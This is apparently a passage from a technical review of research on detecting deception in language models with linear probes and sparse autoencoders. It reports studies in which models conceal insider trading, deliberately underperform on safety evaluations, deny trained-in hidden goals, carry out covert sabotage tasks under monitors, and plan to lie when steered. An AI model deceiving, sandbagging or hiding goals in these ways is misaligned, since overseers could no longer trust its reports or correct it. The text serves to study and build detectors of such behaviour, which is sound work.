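A truth direction can show that a model represents a statement as false, but detecting when a model deliberately misleads people is harder. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with public weights. One training set used instruction pairs like those of Zou and colleagues, and the other used simple role-plays in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. In the much more realistic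 tests, the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, tested linear probes on agents playing a social deduction game, and the probes also reached AUROCs above 0.95 on deception unlike their training data.

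These results are striking for probes trained on such simple text, but ordinary chat is easy to tell apart from insider trading. Natarajan and colleagues note that the instruction-pair probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and that follow-up work found it also flagged fiction and role-play.

### A wider test

Liars' Bench tests the same kind of probe on several kinds of lie. Its authors trained a probe on instruction pairs and read it at layer 20 of Llama's 80 layers. Al Zami and colleagues then followed the same recipe at layer 40, the middle of the model. The AUROCs on Llama's own lies were:

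| What the model lies about | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince the user of something false | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Facts, when encouraged to lie | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Its insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |

Neither layer is reliable. Moving the probe to the middle of the model improves detection of the lies about knowledge but worsens detection of the ones about insider trading. Even the improvement is partial. The benchmark sets its threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, and at that threshold the layer-40 probe flags none of the 139 knowledge lies, although it ranks them well.

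The activations do contain the information a detector needs. Liars' Bench trained a probe on examples of the knowledge lies themselves, and it scored 0.97. Changing the method used to find the direction doesn't help much. Moustafa and colleagues tested logistic regression, difference of means and the two-dimensional truth subspace on the knowledge lies of another model, Mistral, at two depths. All three scored between 0.13 and 0.19, because the training data they shared led them to the same error.

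### A worked example

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, *x* and *y*. *x* measures how strongly the model represents its reply as false, and *y* measures how much the reply is worded as a denial. In the training data, most lies are denials, such as "I have no information about that", and the activations for lies average (1, 2). Most honest replies are plain answers, and their activations average (0, 0).

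Difference of means gives the direction (1, 2), so a reply's score is x + 2y. (Dividing by the length of the direction wouldn't change the ranking.) The average lie scores 5 and the average honest reply 0, which makes 2.5 a natural threshold. Now take two replies of kinds that the training data lacked:

- An honest denial, at (0, 2), scores 4, and the probe flags it.
- A lie without a denial, at (1, 0), scores 1, and the probe misses it.

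The probe would look excellent on any test set that resembled its training data, even though its direction gives wording twice as much weight as the intended concept. If the researchers had used honest denials for comparison, so that the honest average was (0, 2), the direction would have been (1, 0) and both errors would have disappeared. A different imbalance could have given wording a negative weight, which would rank lies phrased as denials below honest answers.

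### Lies with the words held fixed

Something similar happens in the knowledge lies of Liars' Bench. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies contain a denial of knowing the answer, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies do. A detector that checked only for this denial, without reading any activations, would catch 90% of the lies and raise false alarms on 7% of the honest replies. Its AUROC would be 0.916, because the AUROC of a yes-or-no detector is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest replies it passes.

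Al Zami and colleagues discovered this while trying to improve on ordinary probes. They applied difference of means to personas, taking the average activation while the model plays deceptive characters and subtracting the average while it plays honest ones. This method needs no labelled lies. The persona direction they started with, built from eight deceptive and seven honest characters, scored only 0.15 on the knowledge lies at layer 20, perhaps because none of the deceptive characters lied by denying knowledge. They then added ten characters, including an "amnesiac witness" and a "feigned novice", who both deny things they know, and honest counterparts.

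The widened direction averaged 0.899 at layer 40 across the five kinds of lie in the table above, against 0.778 for the instruction-pair probe. It scored 0.912 on the knowledge lies, but a version built only from the new characters showed that this score came from detecting denials. That version flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge.

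To remove differences in wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For comparison, they scored the same replies along 1,000 random directions. Random directions can score surprisingly well here because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions and so differ in many ways besides honesty. On Llama, the widened persona direction scored 0.721, below the random directions' 97.5th percentile of 0.733.

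They then built a *knowledge direction* designed to leave wording out. They took 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and wrote the same denials into the model's reply after every question. The direction is again a difference of means:

k = μ(denial, answer known) − μ(denial, answer unknowable)

Since both sides contain the same replies, the words of the reply cancel out. On replies with matching words, the results over four models were mixed:

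| Model | Lies / honest denials | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Top of random range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 78 / 112 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 494 / 729 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 435 / 128 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 34 / 85 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly beats random directions on Llama and Mistral and narrowly beats them on Qwen. It doesn't beat them on Gemma, but 34 lies are too few to support a firm conclusion there. Only the opening sentences match on Gemma. The diagnosis that persona directions track wording doesn't hold for every model either. On Mistral, the original persona direction scored 0.784, above the random range.

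Even the good results have other possible explanations. The two sets of questions differ in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. On Llama, the ordinary instruction-pair probe did about as well on the identical sentences, at 0.779. Outside this controlled test, the knowledge direction also depended on wording. It scored 0.865 on all the knowledge replies, but 0.349 after Al Zami and colleagues removed the part that responded to denials. They also tested the direction on models that other researchers had trained to know a user's gender and deny it. It scored 0.861 on the Llama version, a little above the random range, and 0.440 on the Mistral one. Al Zami and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with a direction for what the model knows but don't establish one.

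These detectors miss too many lies to be usable in practice. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the best of six detectors caught 47% of the lies on Llama, 43% on Gemma, 23% on Mistral and 3% on Qwen. In a public lie-detection contest, the combined persona and knowledge detector would have come 16th of 30. The leading entries used active methods, such as asking the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

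### Instructions and personas

A direction can pick up more than wording. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts in the replies, the layer and the choice of tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. The result was almost the same on Llama-3.3-70B.

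They then wrote instruction pairs for particular types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, raised this by 0.032, and choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108. Most of the gain came from hard cases. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe trained on "pressure dishonesty" scored 0.697. On a set where the model was told to lie, the standard probe already scored 0.984, which left little room for improvement.

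The 0.108 is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best-scoring probe for each dataset after seeing the scores, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that developers could get close to it if they knew the type of deception in advance. They recommend that developers decide which type of deception worries them most and build a probe for it. That makes sense for monitoring, but it is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to find one circuit, since probes that work on different lies may be detecting different mechanisms, or just different instructions.

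Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested that second possibility directly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. In one dataset, the model has to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is true but disobeys the instruction, while "[11]" is false but obeys it. They ran eight earlier probes on Llama-3.3-70B, including versions of those by Zou, by Marks and Tegmark, and by Goldowsky-Dill. Seven scored below 0.4, several below 0.1. The eighth scored 0.956 but was no more reliable, because on two of the four other tests it tended to rank false answers above true ones. The other seven were largely responding to disobedience, likely because developers train models to be honest, so in most data a lie also breaks instructions.

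Von Klinski and colleagues' other main test used personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes scored well when each false answer followed the persona's instructions and each true answer followed the ordinary assistant's. When both answers followed the persona's instructions, the score of Goldowsky-Dill's instruction-pair probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant believes. If a flat-earther persona sincerely believes the earth is flat, the drop is not a failure to detect lies, but it still shows that the probe's readings depend on the persona.

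Better training data helped a great deal. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on simple facts, negated facts, and questions where obeying the instructions meant giving the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on the persona test and 1.000 on the bracket test. The perfect score is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to separate truth from obedience, but the persona result is evidence that a single direction can track what the assistant takes to be true even when its persona changes. Other confusions probably remain, since one earlier probe on a newer Gemma model passed the bracket test and two similar tests but scored 0.171 on the persona test.

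Ordinary training data may also contain a good direction that the usual methods miss. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with role-play data, and it scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading. They then split the role-play activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and searched for the few that transferred best. A probe limited to 13 of these components scored 0.929, but the search used labelled examples of insider trading, which a real monitor wouldn't have. When a language model instead chose the components that seemed most general from their descriptions, the score was still 0.881. The components that the original probe relied on most were not the ones that transferred.

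### More data and larger probes

The best evidence in favour of probes is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. The team collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, half of them containing a falsehood. They avoided most of the trouble with defining belief by labelling a statement as a knowing falsehood when it contradicts something already established in the conversation. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. For comparison, when Anthropic researchers had GPT-5 recheck deception examples from 12 settings against the full facts, about 25% of the labels changed.

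Three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, and "No" is the reverse. The data includes all four combinations, so a probe can't succeed by learning the words of the reply, as it could in the worked example.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on agents that were given an ordinary task and told to carry out a hidden one as well. After each action they inserted a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". Their best AUROCs were 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of environments, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning. The margin was larger at a strict threshold that allowed false alarms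 on 1% of harmless steps, where one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than the main text monitor did. Some leading commercial models did worse as monitors, largely because their providers blocked many of the requests. The probes were still improving at the largest amount of data available.

The results on identical words matter more for honesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues used *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known flaw. Two of these denied the same hidden goal in the same words, but only one had the goal and was lying. A probe separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.995. Any general difference between the two models could have shifted the scores, but other tests stayed inside one model and compared false denials of its real goal with honest denials of goals it didn't have. In those tests, the AUROC was between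 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight model organisms. This is a marked improvement on earlier results. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that the performance of every activation-based detector dropped sharply on models trained to lie.

The weak cases were two models that hid a user's gender, which scored 0.81 and 0.83, and one that hid its habit of doing badly at maths, which scored 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last model doesn't necessarily believe it has the habit, so its denial may not be a lie. They have some evidence for this explanation, which could otherwise be used to excuse any similar failure. The score rose to 0.93 after an example of the behaviour appeared in the conversation.

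Another model promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers and denied doing so. The probe flagged 94% of these lies at a 2% false-alarm rate. The same model behaved normally with free-tier users. It also denied having the goal to them, and the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona believes it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe is correct about that persona but would do little to help an auditor on the free tier find the goal.

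The best of these probes, including a small transformer that reads several tokens and six layers at once, are not directions. Simpler probes that average linear classifiers over layers scored within 0.05 of the transformer on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3, the largest, they scored 0.89 to the transformer's 0.98. On the hidden goals, comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well as the transformer probe. So there is strong evidence that the models carry usable information about their own falsehoods, much of it linear, but weaker evidence that any one direction holds all of it.

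Most of the FIBS data is artificial, and few of the transcripts contain reasoning. FAR.AI's follow-up, *SynthDeception* (2026), has more realistic but still synthetic scenarios with agents in several fields of work. FAR.AI uses it to train new probes and to test how the FIBS probes perform as models grow. Other groups are taking the same approach to related behaviour. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies it to models that cheat to get a high score.

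### What a direction gives a circuit search

For someone looking for a circuit, a direction is a target to trace back from. Since the residual stream is a sum, so is its projection onto a direction *d*:

h · d = (token vector) · d + Σ (output of component c) · d

with one term for every attention head and MLP up to that layer. The largest terms show which components write most strongly along the direction, and those are the natural ones to patch or ablate first. A detector that combines many layers in a nonlinear way may catch more lies, but it doesn't split up so neatly.

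The sum measures honesty only as well as the direction does. In the worked example, where the score is x + 2y, a head that writes one unit of "worded as a denial" contributes 2 and a head that writes one unit of "the model knows this is false" contributes 1, so the search would rank the wording head first. If the direction tracks instructions, the search will lead to heads that copy information from the prompt. These heads do affect instructed lies but may play no part in lies the model comes up with itself. If the direction tracks persona, the search will lead to whatever keeps the model in character. In each case, the researcher could find a real circuit and confirm it with careful experiments, but still be wrong about what it is for.

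A direction can also track the right concept without having much effect on the model's answer. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked four families of models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. They called 41 to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6% normally, and the truth probes' readings moved with the answers. But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13%. Ghosh is less sure of the mechanism than of the effect, and tested only linear probes. Still, tracing these directions backwards would have explained the probes' readings but very little of the models' answers.

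It is therefore worth steering along a direction before tracing it. Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama in 27 role-plays where the model had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. Without steering, it disclosed the fact 48% of the time. Steering along the persona direction cut this to 20%, but the replies also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the effect may come from style. With steering along the instruction-pair probe's direction, the rate was 39%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

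When Al Zami and colleagues subtracted the knowledge direction, with no pressure on the model to lie, the rate at which Llama denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions rose from 5% to 70%, even though it still gave those answers when asked for them directly. Random directions of the same size raised the rate by at most 10 percentage points. The run was small, and they call the result only suggestive. If it replicates, the direction affects what the model reports about its own knowledge, so it is a reasonable place to start tracing a circuit. The steered model may not have been lying, though, because steering may have changed its beliefs about what it knows, which would make its false denials honest mistakes.

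## What do sparse autoencoders find that bears on honesty?

Any direction fitted to labelled lies also reflects whatever else sets those lies apart from the honest replies. To get around this, researchers can collect directions without labels and look for honesty among them afterwards. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each of a model's activations as a sum of a few of them. In the best case, the dictionary would have separate entries for "worded as a denial" and "the model represents this as false", and researchers wouldn't need carefully matched examples to distinguish the two.

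### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The *encoder* takes an activation *h* and computes a strength for every entry *i* in the dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

The *decoder* then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the entries' directions *dᵢ*, each of length one, in proportion to those strengths:

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all of these vectors and constants to minimise, over a great many activations,

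‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error and λ Σᵢ fᵢ is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of entries for every activation, and there would be no reason to expect any one of them to be meaningful. Researchers call each entry a feature and hope that it corresponds to one concept.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is in an error term that no feature describes. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that were.

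*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Training an SAE requires no examples of lies, but someone still has to decide which of its features count as honesty features. Researchers can have a language model label each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, then search the labels for words like "deception". They can also compare each feature's average activation on lies and on honest replies, but this requires labelled examples, which may be flawed. Or they can steer with a feature and see whether the model starts or stops lying. These methods often pick out different features.

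### Honesty features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues searched Claude 3 Sonnet's features for ones that might matter to safety and found several related to honesty. A feature for secrecy activated on talk of black ops and anonymous donations. One for biding time activated on passages about people who wait years for revenge, and one for treacherous turns activated on complaints about companies that bring in adverts once they dominate a market. A feature for sycophantic praise activated on lines such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable". These examples are about people and fictional characters, and the text used to train the SAEs contained no conversations in Claude's chat format.

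To test what the features did, the researchers *clamped* them, fixing a feature's strength at a multiple of its highest observed value. With the secrecy feature at five times its maximum, Claude planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. With the sycophantic praise feature at five times its maximum, it effusively praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses".

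Scaling Monosemanticity used features to correct a false statement by Claude. When asked to forget a word, Claude claimed it had, though a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its context. One of the features active just before this reply was for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Clamping it to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget things. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

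It is hard to say what this demonstration shows about lying. Claude's claim was false, but Claude may have been playing along with an odd request rather than asserting something it represented as false. Setting a feature to twice its maximum also puts the model in a state it would never reach on its own. The experiment shows that the dilemma feature can change the answer, but not that the original answer was false because that feature was too weak.

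When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, Claude produced racist text, but they point out that this doesn't mean it would do so in normal operation. They are more interested in when deception features are active than in whether they exist. Even an active feature may have an innocent explanation. For example, a feature for harmful AI might be active because Claude is explaining that it is harmless. The researchers also had trouble measuring how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present, which for a lie detector is the share of lies it would catch.

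They did find one advantage of sparse autoencoder features over directions built from labelled examples. They built difference-of-means directions from the same few examples they had used to find some of the features, but couldn't interpret these directions and in most cases couldn't steer the model with them. Because they used so few examples, the result may be weak evidence about probes trained on thousands.

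### Why a label may not match a feature's function

A label written from a feature's top examples describes what activates the feature, but the feature's effect on the output depends on how later layers use it. A feature labelled "deception" might respond to stories about liars and play no part when the model itself lies.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, looked for this mismatch. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret factions. Each model received a transcript of five invented rounds and part of a sixth. The model was the hidden leader of one faction, and the other players were demanding to know its allegiance. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. In Gemma, features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies, and only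 a feature for secrecy was reliably active.

They then tried steering Llama-3.3-70B in a version of the game about snails and slugs. They adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, identity and concealment, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The model, secretly the chief slug, kept saying it was a snail. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked. But suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, though it badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" could also make the model lie where it otherwise wouldn't.

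The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each model had only 2 to 30 trials and the prompt began by ordering it to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. A bluff in a game may not involve the same features as a betrayal. DeLeeuw and colleagues also report that unlabelled features successfully separated replies that carried out insider trades from refusals. But those replies differ in whether the model traded, and the features that separated them best had labels like "Securities market regulation".

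The labels themselves may be partly to blame. agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* cites a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs with automatic labelling seemed to work about as well on models with random weights as on trained ones. If the procedure finds plausible labels in a network that has learned nothing, a "deception" label is weak evidence that the feature represents deception.

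Steering is the usual check on a label, but a single steering test can also mislead. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered small models at many strengths. One feature in a Qwen model was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model wrote that it was only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's replies to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. A moderate increase in the feature, which should have produced more disclaimers, made the model talk like a contemplative philosopher, and a large increase eliminated the disclaimers. Many of the steered Qwen replies were partly incoherent, but a Gemma model made a similar switch, from disclaimers to a collective "we", without this incoherence. If an "honesty" feature behaved like this, turning it up to make a model more honest might change its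 style of speech instead.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered with three features together. Suppressing any one left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three turned them into sentences full of placeholders. A strict detector found this damage in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they steered just as hard along random directions. This pattern resembles the behaviour of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. If several features can each support a lie, each will seem unimportant when suppressed alone, and suppressing them all may break the model, as it sometimes did in the snail game.

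### What a ranking of features can and cannot tell

A researcher can rank features without labels, by how much more active they are on lies than on honest replies. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that no such ranking can in general predict what steering or ablating a feature will do.

The proof is short. Let *F(h)* be some output of the model, such as the log-probability of an answer. The prompts in a dataset produce activations that differ from one another only along certain directions. Take a direction *z* at right angles to all of those, and one of the observed activations, *h₀*, and define a second function

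G(h) = F(h) + z · (h − h₀)

z · (h − h₀) is zero on every observed activation, so *F* and *G* give the same outputs. Any correlation, difference of means or probe fitted to the data is therefore the same for both. But if an intervention moves the activation by *u*, its effect under *G* differs from its effect under *F* by z · u. That difference can be any number unless *u* lies entirely within the directions in which the observed activations vary.

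Researchers can instead predict an edit's effect from the model's own gradient, ∇F, which measures how the output responds to a small change in any direction. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt, and the predicted effect of an edit Δ(h) is the average of Δ(h) · ∇F(h). Guo and colleagues tested this on factual completions in four combinations of model and SAE. When they ablated single features, predictions from the gradient about whether the output would rise or fall were correct in 91 to 97% of cases, while predictions from probes were correct in 17 to 35%, worse than chance. In one example, a Gemma model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40.

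None of these tasks involved honesty, but the proof applies to any output, so it casts doubt on lists of "deception features" that rest only on activations. The remedy also needs an output to differentiate, which is easy to define if the lie is "Sydney" and hard if it is a paragraph that leaves something out. Another option is to choose features from the start by the effects of steering them. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* used a related kind of network and counted a feature as deceptive only if steering it flipped a model between revealing and hiding a secret key.

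### Why the dictionary may not contain honesty

So far the trouble has been choosing the right feature. The dictionary may also have no single feature to choose.

*Feature splitting* happens when a larger dictionary divides one concept among several features. A small SAE might have one feature for lying, while a larger one has separate features for lying to a spouse, lying to the police and denying a hidden goal. Ablating one of these leaves the others active. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe tend to steer about equally well, and recommends adding such neighbours to the top-ranked features. This may recover some of the split features, if the probe's direction is correct.

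*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A general feature stays in the dictionary but fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover, because a narrower feature activates instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. In the earlier two-dimensional example, *x* measures "represented as false", *y* measures "worded as a denial", and the average lie is at (1, 2). An SAE with one feature for each dimension would reconstruct that lie with strengths 1 and 2, for a penalty of 3λ. With a dedicated feature for lying denials, pointing along (1, 2), it would need only one strength of √5, for a penalty of about 2.24λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so if such lies are common enough, training will tend to create the dedicated feature. The "represented as false" feature would then respond to other lies but miss those phrased as denials, and a researcher who tested it only on plain falsehoods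 would wrongly conclude that it worked.

The features also depend on how the autoencoder is trained, not just on the model under study. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite work by Leask and colleagues showing that no basic set of features stays the same when the dictionary changes size. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the openness-and-honesty feature came from a dictionary of 1 million features and the treacherous-turns feature from one of 34 million, and neither necessarily has an exact counterpart in the other dictionary. Two training runs of the same size can also differ, since each starts from random weights and many dictionaries can achieve nearly the same loss. If an "honesty" feature appears in one run but not the next, it is hard to argue that it is one of the model's own units.

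Some concepts are not single directions at all. Engels and colleagues, whose work Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite, found features that need several dimensions, and showed by intervention that the model computes with the whole subspace. Lying could easily be a concept of this sort, because it is a relation between a belief and an assertion. Suppose a model represents "I believe this claim" as +1 or −1 along one direction and "I am affirming this claim" as +1 or −1 along another:

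| | Affirms it (+1) | Denies it (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it (+1) | Honest | Lie |
| Disbelieves it (−1) | Lie | Honest |

If replies are plotted by whether the model believes a claim and whether it affirms that claim, the lies sit at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the honest replies. An SAE could learn one feature for denying what the model believes and another for affirming what it disbelieves, but neither would represent lying in general. An SAE could learn a general lying feature only if an earlier component had already compared the model's belief with its assertion and written the result into the residual stream.

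Finally, the SAE may leave the concept out of its reconstruction. Consider a feature at right angles to all the others, with true strength *a*. The best strength *f* for the SAE to assign minimises (a − f)² + λf, where λ sets the size of the sparsity penalty. That strength is a − λ/2, or zero if *a* is less than λ/2. Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5, so this ideal SAE would ignore anything weaker than 2.5. They had rescaled the activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. In a model with 4,000 dimensions, a signal of strength 2 therefore makes up a thousandth of the average squared length. If that signal meant "this is a lie", a probe might read it well even though the SAE left it out to reduce the penalty. Many newer SAEs penalise the number of active features instead of their strength, but they still drop a signal if including it would add more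 to the penalty than it takes off the reconstruction error.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

If SAE features correspond to a model's real concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They built SAE probes by fitting a logistic regression to the SAE features that differed most between the two classes, often 16 or 128 of them. Their main test measured whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options improved results. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on test data.

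SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but having them available made the average result slightly worse. They didn't help on average when training data was scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. They often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, which is where improvement would matter most for a lie detector. A later post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes a recurring pattern in which SAEs looked promising until the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to win, tried hard to find a strong alternative.

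In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar results on detecting harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe on a Gemma model had an AUROC above 0.999, even on new jailbreaks and new datasets. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions lost information. Compared with probes on the original activations, probes on the reconstructions did about 0.002 worse on familiar data and 0.048 worse on new data. The team decided to lower the priority of fundamental SAE work.

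The DeepMind team's result concerns harmful intent rather than deception, but the team mentions that Apollo Research had also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Moustafa and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on Liars' Bench, using a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and a ready-made SAE with 131,072 features. They trained logistic probes on a separate collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The last two columns give the AUROCs of probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie. These probes read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

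| What the model lies about | Activations | SAE features | Activations, same lies | SAE features, same lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince the user of something false | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

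The SAE kept nearly all the information a probe could use here, so lost information isn't the main problem. The probes had learned the wrong combination from other kinds of lie, and rewriting the activations as SAE features didn't correct it. This SAE was trained on the base model, and one trained on chat might do somewhat better.

Even readability may not require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues could find flaws in their datasets without one. Yoo and Skapars used a language model to choose principal components, which were also readable and can be computed without training a separate dictionary. Their method helped less on tasks other than insider trading, though. On deliberate underperformance, it raised the AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.662.

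Sam Marks of Anthropic argued in reply to the DeepMind results that experiments like these test the wrong thing. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers, because we have no strong reason to expect a classifier that uses few concepts to generalise well. He thinks dictionaries are more useful when no dataset can isolate the behaviour of interest. His example is the difference between telling people what they believe and telling them what the model believes, which also separates the human simulator from the direct translator. If researchers could see that a classifier relied on a feature for what the human believes, they could remove that feature. Marks and his colleagues had used this method to stop a classifier from relying on gender, although deleting gendered words also worked well.

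This is the best argument for using SAEs to study honesty, and it depends entirely on identifying features correctly. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the situation would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. The FIBS probes suggest that this is a fair point for many kinds of lie, but collecting more data doesn't help with questions no human knows the answer to.

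Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, later said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". He still cited an exercise in which a team with an SAE was the fastest to find a model's hidden goal. But he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because too much of the model will remain unexplained.

### Do well-chosen features steer better?

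Defenders of SAEs reply that researchers have been steering with the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish *input features*, which respond to particular words, from *output features*, which make the model write particular words. To find output features, they work out which tokens a feature's direction promotes, amplify the feature after a neutral prompt such as "In my experience,", and measure how much more likely those tokens become. Few features are strong in both roles. One feature responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school". Amplifying another feature, for hair, produced coherent sentences about a girl's hair.

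They then discarded features with low output scores and ran AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following instructions and for including the intended concept.

| Method (Gemma 2 9B) | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all features, in the new study | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |
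| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it comes from other differences between their experiment and the original one. Filtering alone raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31, which is still enough to beat difference of means comfortably. Jørgensen and Hansen also scored close to LoRA by matching features to topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and then filtering by output score. Prompting still scored much higher, but that matters less to someone looking for a circuit, since a prompt that makes a model honest doesn't show which parts of the model changed its answer.

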